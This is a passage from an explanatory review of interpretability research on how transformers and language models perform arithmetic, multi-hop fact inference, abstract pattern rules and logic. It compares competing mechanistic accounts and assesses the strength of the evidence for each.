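Other networks have similar limits. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) trained a three-layer transformer to follow chains of facts. The transformer was perfect on three steps, but its accuracy fell to 46.1% on four and 25.1% on five. The paper's theory had predicted that four steps would work only if the facts came in certain orders. A model can overcome this limit by writing out its intermediate steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that even a one-layer transformer can learn to find paths in trees this way, including trees it has not seen.

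### From an algorithm to a guarantee

Knowing the algorithm can also make it possible to prove how accurate a network is. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) did this for one-layer, attention-only transformers trained to pick the largest of K numbers. The most direct proof is to run the network on every possible input. For four whole numbers from 0 to 63, that takes 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, runs, and each additional number multiplies the total by 64.

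An explanation can make the proof much shorter. Suppose the explanation is that an attention head focuses on the largest number and copies it to the output. Leaving position aside, the head's attention score depends only on the number it attends to and the number in the last place, where the answer appears. A table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 scores then covers every input, and a few similar tables cover the copying. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a program called a verifier that takes the weights and the explanation and returns a worst-case bound on accuracy. Here it would calculate the most harm that attention to smaller numbers could do. Because the verifier checks everything against the weights, a poor explanation weakens the guarantee but doesn't make it false.

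In these experiments, better understanding led to shorter proofs, and the researchers could judge how faithful an explanation was by how tight the bound was. Unlike a test score, the bound also covers untested inputs, but only those from the distribution that the proof specifies.

The main obstacle is that explanations never fit the weights exactly, and a proof has to assume the worst about the errors that remain. Suppose 100 such errors can each move a score up or down by 0.01. If their directions are random, they typically add up to about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for 1. When the right answer leads by 0.5, the network will almost always be correct, yet the proof fails. These errors compound from layer to layer, and large models have many layers. They also have MLPs, which the 2024 study left out. The study suggests settling for guarantees about typical errors instead of worst-case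 ones. A proof also needs an exact definition of the task and its inputs, which most reasoning tasks don't have.

### Looking for the same signs in larger models

In each brittle network, part of the mechanism works only for values that appeared in training. The network for the light has learned particular counts, and the upper layers of the composition network hold only the facts that training used there. But the comparison and rotation networks use the same parts in the same way for every input. Someone who has found a circuit in a larger model can therefore check whether it handles all inputs through the same parts, and whether any step is a lookup table with missing entries. If a problem needs more steps than the layers can carry out, and the model writes out no intermediate work, it must be getting its correct answers by some other method.

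These signs may be much harder to find in a large model. The small networks each learned a single task with a known algorithm, usually with one token for each number or object. Many of them also kept training long after they fitted their data, which gave weight decay time to remove the memorised solution. A large model learns many tasks from text and may keep memorised answers, heuristics and general circuits side by side. Even the one-layer addition network took a lot of manual work to interpret. As of 2026, Barez and colleagues still regard grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely.

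The weaknesses may well carry over to large models. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested pretrained models, including closed frontier ones, on long state-tracking problems at four levels of difficulty. None robustly solved the third level, where a variable's new value depends on its old one. Such failures would be expected if large models also rely on partly learned shortcuts, but the result concerns only the models' answers, and other causes could produce the same failures. There is more direct evidence that some of the sound parts recur, since mid-sized language models also represent numbers with rotation-like codes.

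## Arithmetic in language models: special-case rules or a general procedure

Large language models learn addition from ordinary text, and researchers disagree about how they perform it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, attributes their arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a rule that covers some of the sums. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, attributes it to the Clock, the rotation method found in the small modular-addition networks. Both groups studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, so differences between models can't explain much of the disagreement.

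### Neurons that each cover some of the sums

Nikankin and colleagues worked mainly with Llama3-8B, in which every whole number up to 1,000 is a single token. To find the arithmetic circuit, they ran the model on a problem such as 226 − 68 and replaced the output of one attention head or MLP at a time with its output on another problem, such as 21 + 17. Only a few attention heads mattered, and each copied one number or the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the second half of the network produced the answer. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four arithmetic operations.

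About 200 neurons per layer in those MLPs, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Plots of each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers showed what it responds to. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158, and its output raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the result has a certain remainder, when the first number is even, or when the two numbers are equal.

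In a simplified example with invented point values, three such neurons could add 36 and 59. The first adds one point to every answer from 90 to 99, the second to every answer that ends in 5, and the third to every answer that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 95 gets all three points. The next-highest answers, such as 92 and 65, get two. No single neuron computes the sum, and the order in which the neurons act doesn't matter.

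The researchers tested this account by removing neurons. When they switched off all the neurons of one heuristic, accuracy on problems the heuristic should help with fell by 29 points on average, from about 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. In a stricter test, they used only the numbers in a problem and its correct answer to work out which heuristics should apply, then removed the best-matching neurons. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. These results are strong evidence that the neurons matter for the problems their assigned heuristics cover.

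The labels are looser, because a neuron matches a heuristic if the problems that activate it most overlap by more than 60% with those the heuristic covers, and it can match several. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation match at least one heuristic. The researchers could not identify a pattern in the remaining 290 or so.

The account is also little help in predicting which sums the model will get wrong. Nikankin and colleagues had expected the model to fail where too few heuristics apply, but in a sample of 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, the incorrect ones had more matching neurons on average. Those neurons pushed slightly less towards the right answer, but the difference was too small to identify the failing sums in advance.

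### Turning circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark started from the vector that stands for a number. They found that nine quantities describe most of what matters for addition:

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

Here h(a) is the residual stream at the token for the number a, and C is a matrix fitted to the model. The first quantity grows steadily with a, while each of the others repeats every T numbers. This is called a helical code because a point that circles an axis while moving steadily along it traces a helix.

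Adding two numbers then means adding their angles on each circle. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period T | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of angles | What follows for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The numbers 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle, so the model needs the steadily growing part or a wave with a longer period to distinguish them. Some neurons do have outputs that repeat every 200 numbers.

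In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two helices to the last position. MLPs 14 to 18 build the helix for the total, and MLPs 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers.

The researchers measured how much of the causal effect the helix accounts for by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and patching in a vector for the right one. At the best layer, the real vector raised the correct answer's logit by 8.34, and the helix's approximation raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much. A general-purpose summary with nine components raised it by 6.13, and a nine-term polynomial by 3.09. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the helix's result, because the helix still worked for numbers left out of the fit and had no effect when fitted to numbers in shuffled order.

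The 86% applies only to the first number's vector, and the match is looser later in the computation. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the 4,587 most important neurons with formulas based on the helices, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. They also couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices into one. They suspect the model uses trigonometric identities, but a model can add on circles in other ways, as the Pizza networks do.

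The evidence is weaker for Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the total had less causal effect. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model may use additional algorithms. It is also by far the best adder of the three, with 98.0% of two-digit sums correct, while GPT-J, the model where the rotation account is best supported, got 80.5% correct. The rotation account also fits some operations better than others. For multiplying by 1.5, the helix recovered only 66% of the real vector's effect and did worse than the general-purpose summary.

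GPT-J's mistakes fit the account quite well. When it gives a wrong number, it is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. As an illustration, if GPT-J scored candidates as the modular-addition network does, with all four circles counting equally, the right answer, 95, would score 4. The candidates 85 and 105 would score 3.81, because they differ from 95 only on the largest circle, while 94 would score 1.12.

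A forgotten carry would also make an answer 10 too low, but it could happen only when the units digits add up to 10 or more. Errors of −10 were not significantly more common in such sums. This result can't rule out a small role for carrying, but it is evidence against ordinary column addition as the main method.

### Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues used an attribution graph to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two paths. One path estimates the sum, with features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" leading to a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other path finds the last digit, with a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

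The rough estimate only has to be within about 5 of the correct answer. An estimate of 89 would be closer to 85 than to 95, so the model would answer 85, which is off by exactly 10, like most of GPT-J's wrong answers.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the feature for 6 and 9 as an entry in a lookup table. Such a table need not be brittle, because a complete set of entries would work for numbers of any length, as the single-digit sums do in column addition. The rough path is more limited, because a feature for sums near 92 does not help with a sum of 4,092.

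The feature also works in contexts that don't look like addition. It is active when the model has to supply the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal was founded was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction from 1995 to 1998, as expected if the model uses the feature to choose the last digit. The feature is also active in a table of astronomical observations, where one period starts at minute 6 and the earlier ones lasted 38 to 39 minutes.

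The model must handle intermediate results differently from final ones. For (4 + 5) * 3, the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to write "9", but they also feed into features that use the 9 in the multiplication, and the model writes 27. Other features, which respond to the type of expression, help determine which effect is stronger.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The graph contains no such procedure. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to calculate them through a separate process.

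### Whether the accounts conflict

Circular representations of numbers are very common in language models, so finding them doesn't show that a model adds by rotating them. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. The vectors for numbers had the same 63 strongest frequencies in every model, while those for ordinary word pieces did not. The exact figure means little, because the researchers chose 63 as the largest cut-off with perfect agreement. Stronger evidence comes from a probe made of sine waves, which could read a number's value in most layers, usually with over 90% accuracy, even when the number appeared in ordinary prose.

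They also tried to repair wrong answers by pushing the model's vectors towards the wave pattern of the correct answer. This corrected up to 30% of errors in multiplication and 42% in division. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that the precision of the waves determines the output's accuracy. However, the intervention supplies the correct answer, so it mainly shows that later layers can use the pattern. The original errors might have come from somewhere else.

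*Convergent Evolution* (2026) clarifies the difference between how a model encodes numbers and how it calculates with them. It reports that wave-like frequencies appear in language models generally, but that an arrangement a linear classifier can separate emerges only with certain combinations of data, architecture, tokenizer and optimizer. When models learn addition from scratch with one token per number, several strategies work, and the optimizer affects which representation they learn.

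A neuron can be both a heuristic and part of a rotation. For example, a wave with period 10 that peaks when the total ends in 5 has a value of 1 for those totals and at most 0.81 for all others, so a neuron that activates only above 0.9 responds only to totals that end in 5. A wave with period 100 that peaks at 95 is above 0.95 from 90 to 100, so a neuron with a threshold of 0.95 looks like a detector for that range. It would also respond from 190 upwards unless the steadily growing part of the helix prevented this. Much of the apparent conflict may arise because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their waves to the neurons' inputs, before any threshold applies, while Nikankin and colleagues plotted activity after that point.

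Claude's two paths fit either description. The rough size could come from the large circle or the range neurons, and the last digit from the small circles or the remainder neurons. All of these versions predict errors of 10, so we can't use GPT-J's mistakes to choose between them.

Researchers still dispute whether the model computes the total once and then reads it from one place. The Clock account requires this, but a bag of heuristics doesn't, because each neuron could respond to 36 and 59 directly and add its own small push towards 95. To test this, researchers could run the model on 36 + 59 and swap the total's circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 for those from 31 + 42 = 73. If the later neurons read the total from these circles, the model should answer 93, the nearest number to 95 that ends in 3. If many of them work from the original numbers, 95 should keep much of its support. The change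 from 1995 to 1998 in Claude comes close to this test and favours a shared last digit, though it is a single example from a different model.

I think both groups are probably describing parts of one mechanism for two-digit addition. It is less clear whether that mechanism is a general procedure, because almost all the evidence comes from numbers that fit into one token.

### Changing the format

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) tests whether a model uses the same heuristic neurons when a problem is written in symbols, Python code or words. Llama-3-8B got 75% of multiplications right in symbols, 97% in code and 65% in words. Yet the most important neurons overlapped across all three formats, and removing the shared ones did much more harm than removing random ones.

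The researchers then took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one. Copying the activity of about 50 neurons per layer repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80% to 85% in multiplication. They conclude that the failures come from wrong activity in a shared circuit, not from separate circuits.

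The overlap supports a shared circuit, but the repairs are weaker evidence than they seem. The copied neurons are in late layers, where a probe can already read the answer in successful runs. Copying them probably transfers the answer itself, which would fix a failure whatever its cause. The heuristics also shift somewhat between formats, since only 31% of the shared neurons got exactly the same labels in all three, but the labels are so loose that this may not mean much.

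Under all the accounts, different formats can feed the same late neurons, so changing the format mainly tests how the model parses the problem. This test can't show whether those neurons apply separate rules or read a rotated total.

### Longer numbers and multiplication

Longer numbers test the procedure itself, particularly in models that read each digit as its own token and have to combine columns. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They argue that the model estimates the carry into a column as a continuous quantity, which they call the carry potential:

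Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1,000 + …

Here r₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, r₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on. For the hundreds column of 123 + 392 + 136, the potential Φ is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51, which rounds down to the correct carry, 1. If the model's estimate of Φ is slightly noisy, most mistakes should occur where Φ is close to a whole number, and the wrong digit should usually be off by one. Wen and colleagues found both patterns. They also found that the model's internal vectors changed gradually with Φ, which we would not expect if the model stored only the finished carry.

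Carry noise and one-digit lookahead predict different results for pairs of sums such as 4,997 + 2,005 and 4,997 + 2,002. A model that looks only one digit ahead always starts both answers with the same digit. The carry potentials for that digit are 1.002 and 0.999, so a model with a noisy carry is close to chance on each sum, and over many such pairs its first digits should sometimes differ.

Noise also makes a fall in accuracy on long numbers hard to interpret. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) proposes that a model fails at each close carry independently, with some fixed probability. If that probability were 10%, the model would get a sum with seven close carries right only 48% of the time, even if its method worked for numbers of any length. This proposal fits the errors of some language models but not all.

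Arithmetic may also be limited by how much of a long number a model can hold in one vector. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, Štefánik and colleagues could read the preceding group of digits from the vector at a long number's last token with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens. A mechanism that needs the whole number in one vector would have trouble with these longer numbers.

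Noisy carries don't explain multiplication errors. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested five small models on 16,991 products. For Qwen3.5-2B on two-digit numbers, the noisy-carry model fitted the errors worse than a flat line. When Qwen got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. For 99 × 55 = 5,445, it would be much more likely to write 5,465 than 5,455.

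This pattern would be expected if the circle with period 2 stayed accurate while the finer ones went wrong. But neurons that respond to odd or even results would produce the same errors, and Bolton and colleagues studied only the models' answers. The pattern was also weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-E2B, which got fewer than 30% of the products right and so may have been guessing too often for the pattern to show. Štefánik and colleagues also found wave-like codes in Llama-3.2-3B, so the code alone doesn't guarantee such errors.

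### Adding in another base

Circles with periods 5 and 10 suit decimal numbers, so changing the base should reveal how much a mechanism depends on these circles. Base 8 uses only the digits 0 to 7, and 36 + 57 is 115 instead of 93. A program that adds column by column only needs to carry at 8 instead of 10. The circle with period 10 and a table entry for numbers ending in 6 and 7 both give 3 as the last digit instead of 5.

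A model could still get 115 by converting the numbers to decimal, adding 30 and 47, and converting 77 back. Its internals should then contain the helix for 77 before it answers, and replacing that helix with the one for 78 should change the answer to 116. A model that answers 93, or any other number ending in 3, has probably applied its decimal mechanism to the written digits, though that mechanism might still be robust for decimal sums.

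## Multi-step inference without written steps

A model that added in base 8 by converting to decimal would have to hold the number 77 without writing it down. Many ordinary questions also require an unwritten middle step. Completing "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" takes two lookups, from the song to John Lennon and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. Researchers call this a two-hop question and Lennon the bridge entity. But a model might also go straight from the song to Yoko Ono, because texts about *Imagine* often mention her. That association gives the right answer here but wouldn't help with a song whose performer has a little-known spouse.

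Researchers make the model answer immediately, without writing out the middle step, and look for the bridge entity in its internal vectors. They do this because written steps don't always match the computation behind an answer, so they wouldn't settle which route the model uses.

### Questions that give away their answers

Removing words from a question is a simple way to detect answers that come from association. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and shortened each in two ways. For example, "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* is" becomes "The spouse of the performer is" when the song is left out, and a model that still answers "Yoko Ono" is probably just naming a popular answer. The second version, "The spouse of *Imagine* is", leaves out the performer, so the same answer suggests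 a direct link between the song and her. Depending on the model, these checks removed about 10% to 14% of the questions.

The checks miss some shortcuts. A model may have memorised the answer to the full question, and neither shortened version would reveal that. The checks can also remove too much, because a model that has the association may also be able to do both lookups.

### Dallas, Texas and a direct link to Austin

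Lindsey and colleagues tested the middle step in the Dallas question by replacing Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal representation of Texas with one of California taken from another question. The model then answered "Sacramento". A memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain why the rest of the mechanism produces the capital of the substituted state.

Other interventions affected the place and the kind of answer separately. Suppressing the features for "capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, while suppressing the features for saying a capital made it name things that aren't capitals. The researchers also swapped in places that are not US states, and some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention to change the answer. The final step from place to capital may therefore work most readily for states.

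The attribution graph also contains a shortcut, a direct link from the Dallas features to the features for saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the two-step route and the shortcut coexist. The swap to California doesn't measure how much each normally contributes. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and chose how strongly to activate the California ones, and a strong enough activation could change the answer even if the shortcut normally contributes more. Their tests also cover only one form of question and a few places, so they can't show how often Claude uses the two-step route.

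### Lookups that finish too late

Biran and colleagues studied a larger set of questions in six older open models. They read a vector by inserting it into a different prompt that leads the model to describe what the vector represents. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, they could read the bridge entity at the last word of phrases like "the performer of *Imagine*" in 46% of the questions the model got right. The bridge entity first appeared at layer 9 on average, and the final answer appeared at the end of the question, around layer 13 or 14.

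Biran and colleagues also collected questions that a model got wrong although it could do each lookup separately. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity appeared around layer 12 for these questions instead of layer 9. They suspected that the model was identifying Lennon too late, when the remaining layers no longer held the fact about his spouse. In two of the six models, however, the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failed questions.

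Back-patching tests this idea on questions the model got wrong. It takes the vector from a later layer in one run and inserts it at an earlier layer in a second run, which gives the model another pass through layers that may hold the missing fact. This corrected between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position.

Those percentages include every question that at least one pair of layers corrected. A 32-layer model has nearly 500 such pairs, so some successes may be luck, particularly when the answer is common. Nobody could yet choose the right pair without knowing the answer. Back-patching is therefore good evidence that many failing models held the facts they needed, but weaker evidence that a late first lookup caused the failures. The researchers also accept that models most likely have other ways to reach the answer.

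### Why knowing both facts is not enough

Nobody can be sure which combinations of facts appeared in a pretrained model's training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. They reused the design of the grokked composition study by Wang and colleagues, in which the conclusions in the training data draw on only 95% of the single facts. The network sees the other 5%, called isolated facts, only on their own.

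The test questions differ in which step uses an isolated fact. The question about the city of Ada's teacher uses one in the first step if "Ada's teacher is Ben" is isolated, and in the second step if "Ben's city is Oslo" is isolated. The table also gives results for a looped network, which uses the same weights in its lower and upper halves.

| Isolated facts in the question | Standard network | Looped network |
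|---|---|---|
| None, but a new combination | 100% | 100% |
| The fact about Ada's teacher | over 80% | 97% |
| The fact about Ben's city | about 0% | 97% |
| Both | about 0% | 84% |

The standard network could use an isolated fact at the start of an inference but not at the end, even after 3.5 million training steps. It recalled all the single facts correctly, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failure.

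To see why starting from an isolated fact worked, the researchers replaced the bridge entity's vector in layer 5 with a vector for the same entity from another fact, for example "Ben" from "Cleo's brother is Ben". If the network represents Ben the same way wherever he comes up, the answer should stay correct. Early in training, the replacement often made the answer wrong. Vectors from ordinary facts began to keep the answer correct as accuracy rose on new combinations. Vectors from isolated facts began to do so later, as accuracy rose on questions that start from an isolated fact. Replacing the vector with noise made the answer wrong, so the network did depend on it.

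Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to a mismatch between layers. When the network recalls Ben's city as a single fact, its lower layers find Oslo, and its upper layers only have to turn the vector for Oslo into an output. When the network has to name the city of Ada's teacher, the lower layers find Ben, and the upper layers have to look up his city. Training on single facts never requires the upper layers to do this lookup, so they learn it only for facts that serve as the second step of some conclusion in the training data.

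Two measurements fit this account. A linear map could predict the final layer's vector from layer 5 almost perfectly for single facts, but did much worse for two-hop questions. Stopping the last three layers from attending back to the position that holds the starting entity or the bridge entity hardly affected accuracy on single facts, but reduced it to nearly zero on two-hop questions. The upper layers do different work in the two cases, though that alone doesn't prove that the difference causes the failures.

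A more direct test gave the upper layers the training they had missed. Between rounds of ordinary training, the researchers fed vectors such as those for "Ben" and "city" into layer 6 and trained the layers from there on to produce the right answer. They did this for the isolated facts without showing the network any two-hop question that used them. Accuracy rose substantially on both kinds of question that the network had failed.

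This supports the diagnosis, but Zhang and colleagues slightly overstate it when they describe the upper layers as mapping rather than reasoning, because those layers look up the city correctly when the fact comes from the 95%. They lack particular facts in a form they can use, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the upper layers need their own copy of the facts. The newer study adds a reason why ordinary training doesn't create that copy.

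Looping solves the problem by making each fact that the lower half learns available to the upper half, much as back-patching returns a vector to earlier layers. This requires the vector for a bridge entity halfway up to resemble the vector for an entity at the input. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when they point the same way, was about 0 in the standard network and 0.81 in the looped one.

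The exact size of the improvement is less clear. In an appendix, the looped network scores about 80% on questions that start from an isolated fact and 60% on those where both facts are isolated, and deeper looped networks do better. On real facts written in ordinary language, a looped GPT-style network correctly answered 79% of questions that end with an isolated fact and 66% of those with two. The experiments test new combinations and isolated facts, but not a third hop. They also don't show that large pretrained models fail for the same reason, although the back-patching results are what one would expect if some do.

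### Three kinds of attention heads for an abstract rule

Associations between facts can't help if the symbols in a question are random. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Yang, Campbell and colleagues gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern and an unfinished third, such as "cup hat cup", "tree lamp tree" and "sun key". The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "sun". If the examples followed ABB, it would be "key". The model solved 95% of such problems when the tokens were chosen at random. The researchers describe three stages in how the model solves them.

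1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads work at the last word of each example. They attend to the earlier copy of that word and bring back its place in the example, which marks the word as an A or a B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads at the end of the prompt attend to these marks and predict that an A comes next.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the word that plays the part of A in the unfinished example, which is "sun".

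They tested this account with pairs of prompts like these (for simplicity, with one complete example each):

| Prompt | Rule | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| cup hat cup, sun key | ABA | sun |
| hat cup cup, key sun | ABB | sun |

In both prompts, the complete example ends in "cup" and the correct answer is "sun". If a head's output at that "cup" represents the word itself, patching it from the ABB prompt into the ABA prompt should change nothing. If it represents the word's role in the pattern (A or B), the patch should push the model towards "key", which neither prompt produces without the patch. The heads whose patched outputs had this effect were in the expected layers and positions.

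Yang and colleagues found the heads using 20 prompts and then removed them on 20 different ones. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove almost all of them to get the same result. The mechanism therefore carries over to new symbols, at least on prompts like these. The experiments tested ABA and ABB patterns but nothing longer. The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads also kept some trace of the words themselves, so the abstraction is approximate. The researchers suggest that this might explain why models' reasoning sometimes depends on its subject matter.

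Random-looking symbols don't guarantee a symbolic mechanism either. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks on the same kind of pattern but restricted some tokens to appearing only as A or only as B. They replaced the internal vector for one rule with the vector for the other and counted how often the answer changed to match. With no restricted tokens, the answer changed on 98% of prompts. When all tokens were restricted, it almost never changed, yet the networks still scored close to 100% on ordinary test questions.

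Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so that tokens that had always been A now appeared as B. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed if all their training tokens had been restricted. Networks with larger vocabularies passed no matter how many tokens had been restricted, so biased data didn't always lead to a brittle strategy. Training on more rules also helped. With 100 unrestricted tokens, the swap worked on 5% of prompts after training on two rules and on 95% after ten.

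### Logic with new names and a new order

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of changes. A typical prompt is "A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is", where ¬ means "not". The answer is True because B is false. Their problems cover 11 rules of logic, with random variable names and with the facts either before or after the expression. Some problems need one step, and others first need the value of an intermediate variable M.

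At each layer, the researchers replaced the information from one part of the prompt with an average. The facts mattered mainly in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the final query in late layers. This sequence appeared in all four models, for both prompt orders and for one and two steps. Because the researchers analyzed each condition separately, the result shows that the computation has a similar layout each time, but not that the same parts of the model carry it out.

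The layout is also weak evidence that a model works out M. A heuristic that reads the facts, combines them crudely and answers could produce the same three stages. Swapping the value of M alone, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas, would be a better test. Chen and colleagues found that the original facts still affect the answer in late layers, and more strongly on harder problems. The models may be reusing facts they need for the last step, or the facts may affect the answer by a route that bypasses M.

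The researchers also identified heads that mark the boundaries between parts of the prompt, heads that carry information to the end of each part, and heads that look up truth values. Removing the highest-ranked heads of all three kinds reduced Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 94.8% to 53.0%, about chance level. Removing random heads from outside these groups did not reduce accuracy. The results were less clear for the other model families. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing any of the three kinds had much the same effect, and in Mistral-7B, removing random heads also greatly reduced accuracy.

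All of this analysis uses pairs of prompts that differ in one fact and have opposite answers, and it includes only pairs where the model answered both prompts correctly. With the facts first, the two Qwen3 models did so on about 75% of pairs, Llama-3.1-8B on 38% and Mistral-7B on 35%. Random guessing would get both right on 25% of pairs, so many of the pairs included for Llama and Mistral may be lucky guesses. The findings are therefore most convincing for Qwen3, and they don't explain how any of the models fail.

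### Which route carries the answer

Finding a sound mechanism in a model doesn't show that the mechanism produced a particular answer. Early in training, Zhang and colleagues' network already answered its training questions correctly, but the answer was visible inside the network before the bridge entity had clearly formed, which suggests that the network had memorised it. Much later, the network answered the same questions correctly by way of the bridge entity. Li and Webb saw a similar change in networks with small vocabularies, which began with a statistical solution and developed the symbolic one only after much longer training. A large model may keep both kinds of solution, as Claude does for Dallas.

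Removing one route at a time may then leave the answer unchanged, as with two edges that carry the same information. Suppose, with invented values, that the route through Texas adds 3 to the score for "Austin", the direct link from Dallas adds 2, and all other capitals stay at 0. Austin still leads by 2 without the Texas route and by 3 without the direct link.

Swapping the middle step is more informative if the new value is as strong as the old one. With California in place of Texas, Sacramento gets 3 from the two-step route and Austin keeps 2 from the direct link, so the answer changes. If another Texan city had a direct link worth 4, the answer would still be Austin, even though the model has the same two-step route. Researchers therefore have to run the swap on each question they care about, because a successful swap for Dallas doesn't show which route decides the answer for Houston.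 A small town may have no direct link, in which case a correct answer depends on the route through Texas.

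## Comparing a model's circuits across variants of one task

A swap that works for Dallas doesn't show how a model answers for Houston, so some researchers look for the mechanism on each variant separately and measure how much it changes. A mechanism that stays the same when names, numbers or wording change could be a general procedure, while one that keeps changing could be a collection of separate rules.

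### Circuit stability

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) turns this idea into a measure. It defines a task, such as adding two numbers, as a probability distribution over questions and their answers. A partition divides the questions into non-overlapping subtasks, for example by the number of digits.

An ordinary circuit either includes an edge or leaves it out. Sun's soft circuit instead gives each edge e a number:

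c(e) = average over the subtask of [L(model without e) − L(model)]

L measures the model's error, so c(e) is how much the error grows when e is disabled. To compare two subtasks, Sun ranks the edges by c(e) in each and computes Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of edges and d is the difference between an edge's two ranks. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

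Suppose a network has five edges, with effects of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 on short sums and 0.6, 0.7, 0.2, 0 and 0.1 on long ones (invented values). The first two edges swap ranks, as do the last two, so Σd² = 4 and Spearman's ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Each swap lowers ρ by 0.1, even though the last two edges hardly matter. In a real model with tens of thousands of edges, random changes in the order of the unimportant ones could lower ρ considerably.

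A model is ε-circuit stable if, for every partition S in a chosen collection, the average correlation between two randomly drawn subtasks is above ε:

min over S of E[ρ(c_s, c_s′)] > ε

Because common subtasks are sampled more often than rare ones, a model can pass the test while using a different circuit on rare inputs, which is often where a brittle strategy fails.

Sun argues that a model's algorithm should be stable across input lengths because the model has finite capacity. If it learned a different algorithm for every length, it would run out of capacity at some length and fail on longer inputs. This is a good argument against a model needing endlessly many algorithms, but not against it using two or three.

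### Sums of different lengths

Sun tested gemma-2-2b, a small Google model with more than 79,000 edges, on 64 addition subtasks, one for each combination of lengths from one to eight digits. With a correlation of at least 0.6 as the standard for calling two circuits equivalent, the subtasks formed about five families:

- both numbers have the same length
- the lengths differ by one digit
- the first number is longer
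- the second number is longer
- the second number has a single digit

At a threshold of 0.4, all the subtasks formed one family, so the sums all seem to rely partly on the same components. As the threshold approached 1, each subtask ended up in its own family. Sun infers that no two subtasks have identical circuits, but sampling error alone would prevent a perfect match even between circuits found from two samples of the same subtask.

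The most informative comparison reverses the order of the numbers, which doesn't change their sum. For some pairs of lengths, accuracy differed by more than 20 points between the two orders, and the model generally did better with the longer number first. This gap alone shows that the model is brittle to order. The circuits for the two orders also fell into different families, which is evidence that the model processes the two orders differently, rather than using one procedure that makes more errors on one order.

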